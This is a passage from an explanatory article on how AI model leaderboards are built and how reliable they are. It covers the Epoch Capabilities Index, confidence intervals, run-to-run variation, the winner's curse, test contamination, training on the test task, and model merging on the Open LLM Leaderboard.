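| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
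| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |

The top four are 1.4 points apart, and each has an interval about 6 points wide, so their order is very uncertain. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved into the top two places.

The intervals describe a model's position relative to the two fixed models, which have no interval of their own. GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, has an interval of 148.6 to 150.8. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small chat model from 2023, has an interval of 32.6 to 71.8.

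The ECI is most useful for comparing models over time. Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable, but the ECI puts GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 on the same scale, even though many tests that suit one are useless for the other. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. After that, it rose by 14 points a year.

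That comparison of speeds is valid only if a point represents the same amount of progress at 130 as at 160. Epoch AI says that in theory it does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the method, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, because the logistic curve is a convenient choice, and a curve of another shape could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. Changing the curve would affect the order of the models much less than it would affect the claim that progress more than doubled in speed.

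Ho and colleagues tested the scale against an outside measure, the "time horizon" from the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single tests. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The index now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 tests, so this check would no longer be independent.

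The method still requires someone to choose the tests, and that choice affects how much weight each one gets. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. A model's ECI also depends slightly on other models' results, which help determine the tests' difficulties and slopes, so it can shift a little when Epoch AI adds new results, even if the model's own scores haven't changed. Adding a model could therefore change the order of the others, which can't happen with a plain mean.

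### How many abilities the scores reveal

The ECI assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Principal component analysis is a common way to check this. It finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If all the tests put the models in the same order with similar gaps, the first component would account for nearly all the variation.

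Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 models and seven tests. The first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. They used the three components to predict results on complex tasks outside the seven tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they fitted the predictions to weaker models only and extrapolated to stronger ones, and these predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or training computation.

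*metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 5,000 models' answers to individual questions on six popular tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. It found one dominant factor, which had a rank correlation of about 0.94 with the models' total scores.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI later analyzed nearly the same data as the original ECI. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variance. The first was roughly the ability the ECI measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

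The strongest contrary result comes from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. Its researchers added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can place both groups correctly. The researchers gave each test-taker four abilities and each test four weights, with strength in one ability able to make up for weakness in another. They named the abilities after the tests that depended on them most:

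| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT (visual physics puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| "Legacy QA" | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

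The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a version with one ability. However, the gain is probably smaller among AI models alone, because the one-ability version also had to fit the human results, where a single scale works worst. The data were also very sparse, with scores for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and test, or about six per test-taker.

Because there were so few scores, repeated runs of the software gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. "Legacy QA" is also a doubtful ability. The eight tests that define it most clearly were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so it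 may partly reflect when developers stopped running them.

AI models' scores on standard tests can fairly be described as nearly one-dimensional, but this description does not fit every kind of test-taker. Even among models, a second dimension seems to separate coding from vision and mathematics.

### Getting by with fewer questions

If a few numbers describe a model well, an operator shouldn't need thousands of questions to estimate them. Suppose half the questions on a large test have a difficulty of 0 and half a difficulty of 2, all with a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 1 would get 73% of the easier half right and 27% of the harder half, or 50% overall. A random sample of 100 questions might contain 60 easy ones and 40 hard ones, and the model would score about 55% on it. An operator who knows the difficulties can correct for this by estimating the model's ability from the 100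 answers and using that estimate to predict its score on the full test.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It uses earlier models' answers to group questions that behave alike, picks one question from each group, and weights it by the group's size. The fitted curves predict the answers to the remaining questions. With 100 questions, the estimates for tests such as MMLU, which has about 14,000, were within about 2 percentage points of the full score on average. A random sample of 100 questions would give a standard error of 5 points for a model that gets half of them right.

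*metabench* cut its six tests to less than 3% of their combined size. Using the short version, Kipnis and colleagues could reconstruct scores on individual tests with a typical error of a little over 1 point, and the average score across all six with an error of less than 1 point.

Both methods need many models to answer all the questions first, which is expensive for a new test. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), Truong and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text. This is called amortised evaluation, because the work of training the predictor is spread over all the questions it later rates. Across 22 tests and 172 models, they found this method more reliable than averaging scores on a subset of questions.

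An error of 2 points is small enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but too large to rank leading models that are a point apart. The shortcuts are also riskiest for unusual models, because the item difficulties are estimated from earlier models' results. A new model with an unfamiliar mix of strengths will get a score closer to what those earlier models would have gotten.

### What a common factor can and can't show

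A strong common factor doesn't prove that models have one general ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all rise together, and a component analysis would find a large first factor that mostly reflected age. Language models differ widely in size, training data and release date, and newer models tend to be better at everything because developers spend more on every area. Ho and colleagues' ability estimates rise roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Developers also train on similar collections of text and aim for many of the same tests, which would make scores rise together even if the underlying skills were separate.

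The factor should also explain less among models of similar strength, just as age explains little about which of two ten-year-olds runs faster. In Ho and colleagues' results, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. A buyer is therefore likely to be choosing between models only a few months of progress apart on the common factor, and their particular strengths may matter more than that gap.

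A model can do considerably better or worse on a particular benchmark than its overall ability predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its own field.

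To show such differences, Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's ability from the tests in one field. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Because Epoch AI scales every version to rise at the same overall pace, the indexes can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

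Defenders of a single number can reply that it only has to predict well, whatever causes the common factor, and on average it does. In Ho and colleagues' data, predictions from one ability estimate per model had an average R² of 0.71 on tests with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on tests with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method predicts, because the same scores were used to estimate the abilities. The check against time horizons is better evidence because it used separate data. A single ability estimate is a good starting point for roughly predicting how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, and probably a better one than the model's score on any one other test.

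An ability estimate can predict test scores well without predicting how well a model does useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

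## How much of a ranking is chance

Every ranking method described so far starts from a finished score table. The scores would have been a little different if the operator had drawn other questions of the same kind, run the models again, or put other tasks in the suite. Any of these changes can reverse the order of two models, even though neither model has changed.

### The questions in the test

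Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, its score on the whole pool is probably near 80%, but not exactly 80%. The standard error gives the typical size of the difference:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For this test, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 80 ± 5.6 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

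The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives DROP as an example, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. For results from Anthropic's models, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and correcting for the grouping raised it to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

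Most people use a score to judge an ability, so it matters to them that another 198 questions would have given a different number, even if nobody draws test questions at random from a pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that the error from the choice of questions disappears for someone who cares only about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

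### Two models on the same questions

Suppose Model F answers 162 of the 198 questions correctly (81.8%) and Model G answers 152 (76.8%), a gap of 5.1 points. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would then be 5.1 ± 8.0 points, which includes zero, so G could be the better model.

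But F and G answered the same questions. Suppose both were right on 147 and both wrong on 31. On the other 20, F alone was right on 15 and G alone on 5. A paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each question, lowers the standard error to 2.2 points. The gap is then 5.1 ± 4.4 points, which is good evidence that F is better. Pairing helps most when two models tend to get the same questions wrong. If F and G had disagreed on 60 questions, with F right on 35 and G on 25, the gap would have been 5.1 ± 7.6 points.

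Wang, a researcher at Meta, made paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, when each model answers each question once, the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. On a 198-question test where models score around 80%, a lead of less than about 5.6 points could therefore be luck.

Detecting a smaller gap takes many more questions. Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. This assumes fairly favourable conditions, with no random variation in the models' answers.

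### Running the same test again

A model's score varies from run to run, and the variation can be large when the model works as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold.

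At temperature 0, a model should always choose its most probable token, but results still varied between runs, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run put new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the problem. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

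Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over its ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between them. For a single run, the standard error formula gives 1.9 points, which covers variation from both the questions and the run. These errors add as squares, so the run accounts for about half of the total variance. Averaging ten runs would bring the standard error down to about 1.4 points, but no number of runs would bring it much below 1.3, because the 500 problems stay the same.

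Repeated runs do more for a paired comparison. Pairing removes much of the error from the questions, since similar models tend to find the same ones hard, but it does nothing about luck on a particular attempt. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve half of them:

| Comparison | Smallest gap unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
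| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Repeated runs of agents can be expensive. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting an improvement of 2 points takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Those figures account only for variation between runs on the same 500 problems. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that a ranking based on completed runs can also depend on which runs happen to complete.

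### How errors combine in an average

Averaging over several tests reduces the error, because good luck on one test partly cancels bad luck on another. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is:

√(w₁² × SE₁² + w₂² × SE₂² + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first test and SE₁ is its standard error. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the equally weighted mean of five such tests has a standard error of 0.7 points. HELM Capabilities has five tests of at most 1,000 questions each, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it by 0.5 points. That lead is therefore too small to show which model would do better on new questions.

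The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has more tests, but several have few questions and carry a lot of weight. The table uses Artificial Analysis's published question counts for six of the components. It shows the largest possible standard error for a single run, which occurs at a score of 50%, and how much that error contributes to the index.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Largest standard error | Contribution to the index |
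|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 6.0 points | 0.90 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 40 | 10% | 7.9 points | 0.79 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 4.4 points | 0.65 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 6.2 points | 0.62 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 3,000 | 10% | 0.9 points | 0.09 points |

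Together these come to 1.5 points, nearly all from the four small tests. The true figure for the six is lower, because Artificial Analysis runs each of the small tests three or five times and many scores are far from 50%. But the table leaves out AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks and a weight of 15%. Claude Opus 5.5's 1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in version 5 is probably not enough to show that it is better, even at the kind of work these tests cover.

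### The tasks in the suite

These calculations hold the set of tasks fixed. *The Benchmark Lottery* varies it, ranking more than 55 models by their mean score on different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produce six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so their scores were probably close together and easy to reorder.

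The choice of tasks also affects rankings in other fields. On VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, a different one of the 32 models won each of the three categories: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the structure of scenes. Rankings on single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, leaving out the path-finding task changed the winner, and leaving out a task on nested lists instead produced a third winner.

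Adding questions to each task doesn't remove the chance that comes from the choice of tasks. If the models have different strengths, a suite with a million questions on each of four tasks could still have a different winner from a suite with four other tasks.

### How reliable HELM's ranks were

In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) directly compared the effects of questions and tasks, using the results of 37 models on HELM Classic's 16 core scenarios. To imitate an equally good choice of scenarios, they drew 16 from the list at random, allowing repeats, so some scenarios counted more than once and others not at all. They made 1,000 such draws and compared the results with HELM's own, then did the same with the questions.

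Their measure of reliability, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the agreement between the original result and the redrawn ones. A high value means that even an unlucky draw would have changed little. They calculated it separately for naming the best model, ranking all the models, and scoring each model.

HELM had more questions than it needed for a reliable full ranking and reliable scores. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking was nearly the same. The choice of scenarios made the full ranking, the scores and the top place all unreliable. The top place was unreliable even when only the questions varied, and Perlitz and colleagues conclude that "discussing the top model is pointless" for HELM as it stood.

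Models one rank apart often swapped places, even with all the questions. For models two ranks apart, a quarter of the questions was enough to bring the average chance of a swap below 5%, and for models much further apart, a hundredth was enough. Readers of that leaderboard could therefore trust a difference of several places but not of one.

Resampling the scenarios is a hard test, because an average draw leaves out about a third of them. It also treats the list as a random sample, although the HELM team chose the scenarios from a map of uses. But the team admitted it often picked datasets for practical reasons, so a somewhat different list would have been just as defensible.

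HELM also grouped 40 datasets into the 16 scenarios, with RAFT's eleven classification tasks counting as one. When Perlitz and colleagues counted each dataset separately, the chance that the top two models would swap places fell from 22% to 14%. Grouping is meant to keep one skill from dominating the total, but Perlitz and colleagues saw little reason for it, because datasets within a scenario ranked the models no more similarly than datasets from different scenarios did. Without grouping, though, RAFT would count eleven times and news summarisation only twice.

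Perlitz and colleagues also criticise the mean win rate, mostly because it depends on which models are listed. HELM's top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, changed places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was included. They expect this to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes, which gives the largest one easy wins. Missing results can also inflate both a mean win rate and a plain mean.

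### Flash-HELM

Since most of the questions added little, Perlitz and colleagues designed Flash-HELM, a procedure that uses fewer of them. They assumed that people care about the exact order at the top but not about whether a weak model is 28th or 31st. Flash-HELM tests a new model on a very small sample and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly in the lower part of the table, testing stops. Otherwise it continues with larger samples, and only a candidate for first place gets the full set of questions.

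On seven models not used in its design, Flash-HELM gave ranks very close to those from the full HELM and cut computation by a factor of up to 200, with the biggest savings on weak models. It keeps every scenario and cuts only questions, so it can be no more reliable than HELM's choice of scenarios.

HELM asked each question three times, each time with a different set of solved examples. Perlitz and colleagues also found that, for the same number of queries, it is better to ask three times as many questions, each with one randomly chosen set.

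### Why the top score is probably too high

If ten equally good models would each score 70% on an unlimited supply of questions, each model's score on a 500-question test would have a standard error of 2 points. The leaderboard would put the luckiest model first. If the chance errors in their scores were independent, the winner would score about 73% on average, 3 points above its true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

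Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this bias on 14 tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified as it stood in February 2026, with 173 entries and two agents tied for first at 79.2%. The method has these steps:

- Draw 268 of the 500 problems at random, with repeats allowed, and rank all the entries on them.
- Take the winner of that draw and subtract its score on all 500 problems from its score on the draw.
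- Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
- Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck has a larger effect in the smaller sample.

The result was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each test in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score was an average of 2.38 points too high before the correction and off by 0.73 after it.

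The same random draws show how uncertain the ranks are. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed agent in 26%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval that contains at least 80% of its ranks across the draws. They go down the leaderboard and put entries in the same tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier has 13 of the 173 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth. With 95% intervals, it has 24 entries.

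| Test | Questions | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| LiveBench, language | 140 | 81 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 4 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 2 |
| LiveBench, all three | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |

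The LiveBench results are encouraging for multi-task suites. Nineteen models share the leading tier for following instructions, but the leading tier has only one model when the three parts are pooled. That result holds for new questions of the same three kinds. It doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which Perlitz and colleagues found to be the less reliable part of HELM, or for variation between runs of the same model.

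Models that share a tier may still differ in ability. The model with the highest score is still the best guess for the strongest, but on 12 of the 14 tests it shares its tier with at least one other model. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from luck rather than cheating.

### What a close rank supports

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared every pair of the top ten SWE-bench Verified submissions. The benchmark's 500 problems come unevenly from 12 software projects, so Huang weighted the projects equally and checked whether one submission was still better by at least 2 points and by more than chance could explain. Five of the 45 pairs had a clear winner, one pair's result depended on how the projects were weighted, and the other 39 were inconclusive.

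The figure of 39 is somewhat harsh. Weighting projects equally widens the intervals, because a project with few problems counts as much as one with many. Some of the gaps were also under 2 points to begin with. But Xu and colleagues used the ordinary scores and also found the leaders hard to separate.

When 45 pairs are tested at the usual 5% standard, about two would seem to have a winner even if all ten submissions were equally good. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for this, no pair had a clear winner. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and also recommends such a correction. A buyer who chose two agents to compare before looking at the table doesn't need the correction.

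More data would not settle every close ranking, because the winner can depend on how the operator defines success. On AgentRewardBench, which covers agents that use websites, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts judged the results, but GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini judged them. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the agents' overall success rate by 7.9 points.

### Leaderboards that publish intervals

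Miller credits Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, with popularizing confidence intervals on leaderboards. Artificial Analysis shows 95% intervals on its image and video generation leaderboards, which also rely on votes. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for its Capabilities Index. For the tests it runs itself, it shows one standard error on either side of the mean. On GPQA Diamond, that mean usually comes from 16 runs.

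Readers need to check which interval a chart's error bars show. Bars that extend one standard error each way cover only about 68% of the likely values. If two models took separate tests and their bars are equally long and just fail to touch, the gap between their scores is only about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce.

Longer bars can mislead in the other direction. Model F's 95% interval runs from about 76 to 87 and Model G's from about 71 to 83. These intervals overlap a good deal, although the paired comparison showed that F is very likely better. Wang points out that one bar per model generally can't show how certain each comparison is, because that depends on how similar the two models' answers are. An operator can solve this by publishing every model's result on every question, so readers can make the paired comparison themselves.

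## Training for the test, and why leaderboards are replaced

A model can rank above equally good models by luck. Developers can also cause this, deliberately or unintentionally, in three ways. They may train the model on the test questions. They may train it on a lot of material in the same format as the test, such as multiple-choice questions, without including the test itself. Or they may make many versions of the model and keep the one with the best score. All three can raise a score by more than they raise the underlying ability, but they need different remedies.

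### Test questions in the training data

Contamination often happens by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where public tests are posted. It can also come from fine-tuning. Hugging Face reported that some instruction sets, the collections of sample requests and replies used to turn a language model into an assistant, included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two tests on version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. People who used those sets could contaminate their models without knowing it.

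Some models that had scored high on GSM8K scored almost 0 on the harder mathematics test in version 2 of the leaderboard. Memorised answers, the difficulty of the new problems, or the faulty answer checker that version 2 used at first could each explain the drop.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a test was in a model's training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, point out that most models have no published figures on this overlap, and that nobody else can measure it without the data. Some developers do check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of tests, looking for identical passages, near duplicates, and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. Comparing meanings is necessary because a search for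 identical text misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested how much cheating could raise scores by training very small, old models directly on HELM Lite's public test sets. One was a version of BART with 69 million parameters, far too small to compete honestly. They trained it on nine of the ten scenarios, leaving out OpenBookQA, the school science test. The table compares six of its scores with the best on the HELM Lite leaderboard in May 2025.

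| Scenario | Best model on the leaderboard | Its score | Small BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| Translation | Palmyra X V3 | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| NaturalQuestions, no passage | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 | 99.8 |
| OpenBookQA (not in its training) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2 | 0.0 |

BART beat every listed model on all nine scenarios it had trained on. Hasan and colleagues don't calculate an overall rank, but by their figures BART would come first on a plain average. Its ten scores average 83.7, while a hypothetical model with the best leaderboard score in every scenario would average 76.7. HELM Lite instead ranked models by mean win rate, under which BART would get about 0.90, with nine first places and one last place. It might not have ranked first, since a model that finished near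 the top in every scenario could score higher.

The score of 0 on OpenBookQA is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model wasn't producing valid answers. When Hasan and colleagues trained the same model on MMLU alone, it scored 89.7% there and less than 3% on each of the other nine scenarios.

This shows what is possible, but it is little evidence of how common it is. A cheat this crude would be easy to spot, because no honest translator matches the reference text closely enough to score 73.8 when the best systems score 26.2. A large model that had trained on a tenth of the questions would be much harder to notice, because it would gain a few points and still do well on everything else.

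### Practising the form of the test

Developers can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as misconduct. From late 2023, developers increasingly reported such practices. Qwen's developers mixed instructions and replies into the main body of training text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams tried different mixtures of training text and used benchmark scores to choose between them.

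To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models without chat training from before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Both gaps fell to half a point after the researchers gave all the models the same extra practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

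The older models improved the most, often from the level of guessing, which suggests the newer ones had already had this training. The researchers also trained copies of the older models on the same material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had over the originals.

Memorised questions could still explain part of the gap on MMLU, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the form of the questions but not their content. They compared results under the joint method, which uses lettered options, with results under the separate method, which does not.

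| Test | Gap between newer and older models, separate method | Gap, joint method | Gap, joint method, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

A model that had memorised the answers should do better with or without lettered options. The newer models did better only with them, so they were mostly better at multiple choice and didn't necessarily know more.

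The correction also changes comparisons between developers. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly outperformed Llama 2 for the same amount of computation, and the Pythia models, which had probably had the least training for the test, did no better than guessing. After it, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Similar effects appeared on five of the six tests in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard and in 36 chat models.

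The newer models were still an improvement in other ways. The comparison holds training computation fixed, and developers had learned to use it to train smaller models on more text. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched the much larger Llama 2 70B and costs far less to run. Someone who uses a model without fine-tuning it also benefits from its training in answering questions. But a buyer who plans to fine-tune the model will supply that training anyway, so the ordinary ranking can be quite misleading for them.

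Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the test to training at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where it gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers therefore propose giving every model the same practice before the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 tests. They measured agreement between tests with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two tests agreed on about 76% of model pairs before the extra training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests.

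Uneven preparation therefore causes some of the disagreement between tests that makes multi-task rankings unstable. The study may overstate this slightly, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six tests with odd results, such as those where fine-tuning failed to help many of the models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The method also requires a training set for each test and a model that can be fine-tuned, which rules out many commercial models.

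The result can also depend heavily on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from various sources, and its score on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example, then answers the test questions repeatedly without seeing the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its own most common one. Changing the solved example moved the score by less than a point.

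Wang and Heckel applied this to a mathematics model from the Qwen family and to versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, the improved versions led the original by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same practice, most of that lead disappeared, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model stayed ahead. They conclude that much of the reported progress was familiarity with the task. However, the practice is a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, similar to the training some of the improved versions had received. It may have taught the original model to reason better, in which case the earlier gains were real but easy to reproduce.

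Aiming at tests openly may also be worthwhile. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, after removing overlap with the test questions. Targeting a varied set of benchmarks produced a more generally capable model than targeting just one, which produced a specialist. If that holds widely, a broad suite is a less harmful target than a single test, because the easiest way to do well on many different tasks may be to become better at most of them.

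### Thousands of versions

Picking the highest-scoring version of a model can inflate its score through the winner's curse, even if no version was trained on anything like the test. If a developer makes 100 equally good versions, each with an independent chance error of 0.7 points in its average, the top scorer will be about 1.8 points too high. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be smaller, but a developer can repeat the process by building new versions from the winners.

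This happened on a large scale on the Open LLM Leaderboard, helped by merging, which combines the parameters of two or more existing models, for instance by averaging them. Merging needs little computation and no further training. According to Hugging Face, some of the top models by June 2024 were the product of more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging.

Merging also spreads contamination. In the discussion thread *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, a user listed merges that included Turdus, a model whose maker had acknowledged that it was contaminated. The user said that every seven-billion-parameter model that scored above the merge NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Many of their makers had probably just picked high-scoring models from the leaderboard to merge.

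A merged model's high score can reflect real improvement. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging several independently fine-tuned versions of a model can produce one that outperforms both the original and every version used in the merge. Fewer than half of the fine-tuned versions beat the original on their own. However, the tests included several from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the study doesn't show how much better the merges would be at other work.

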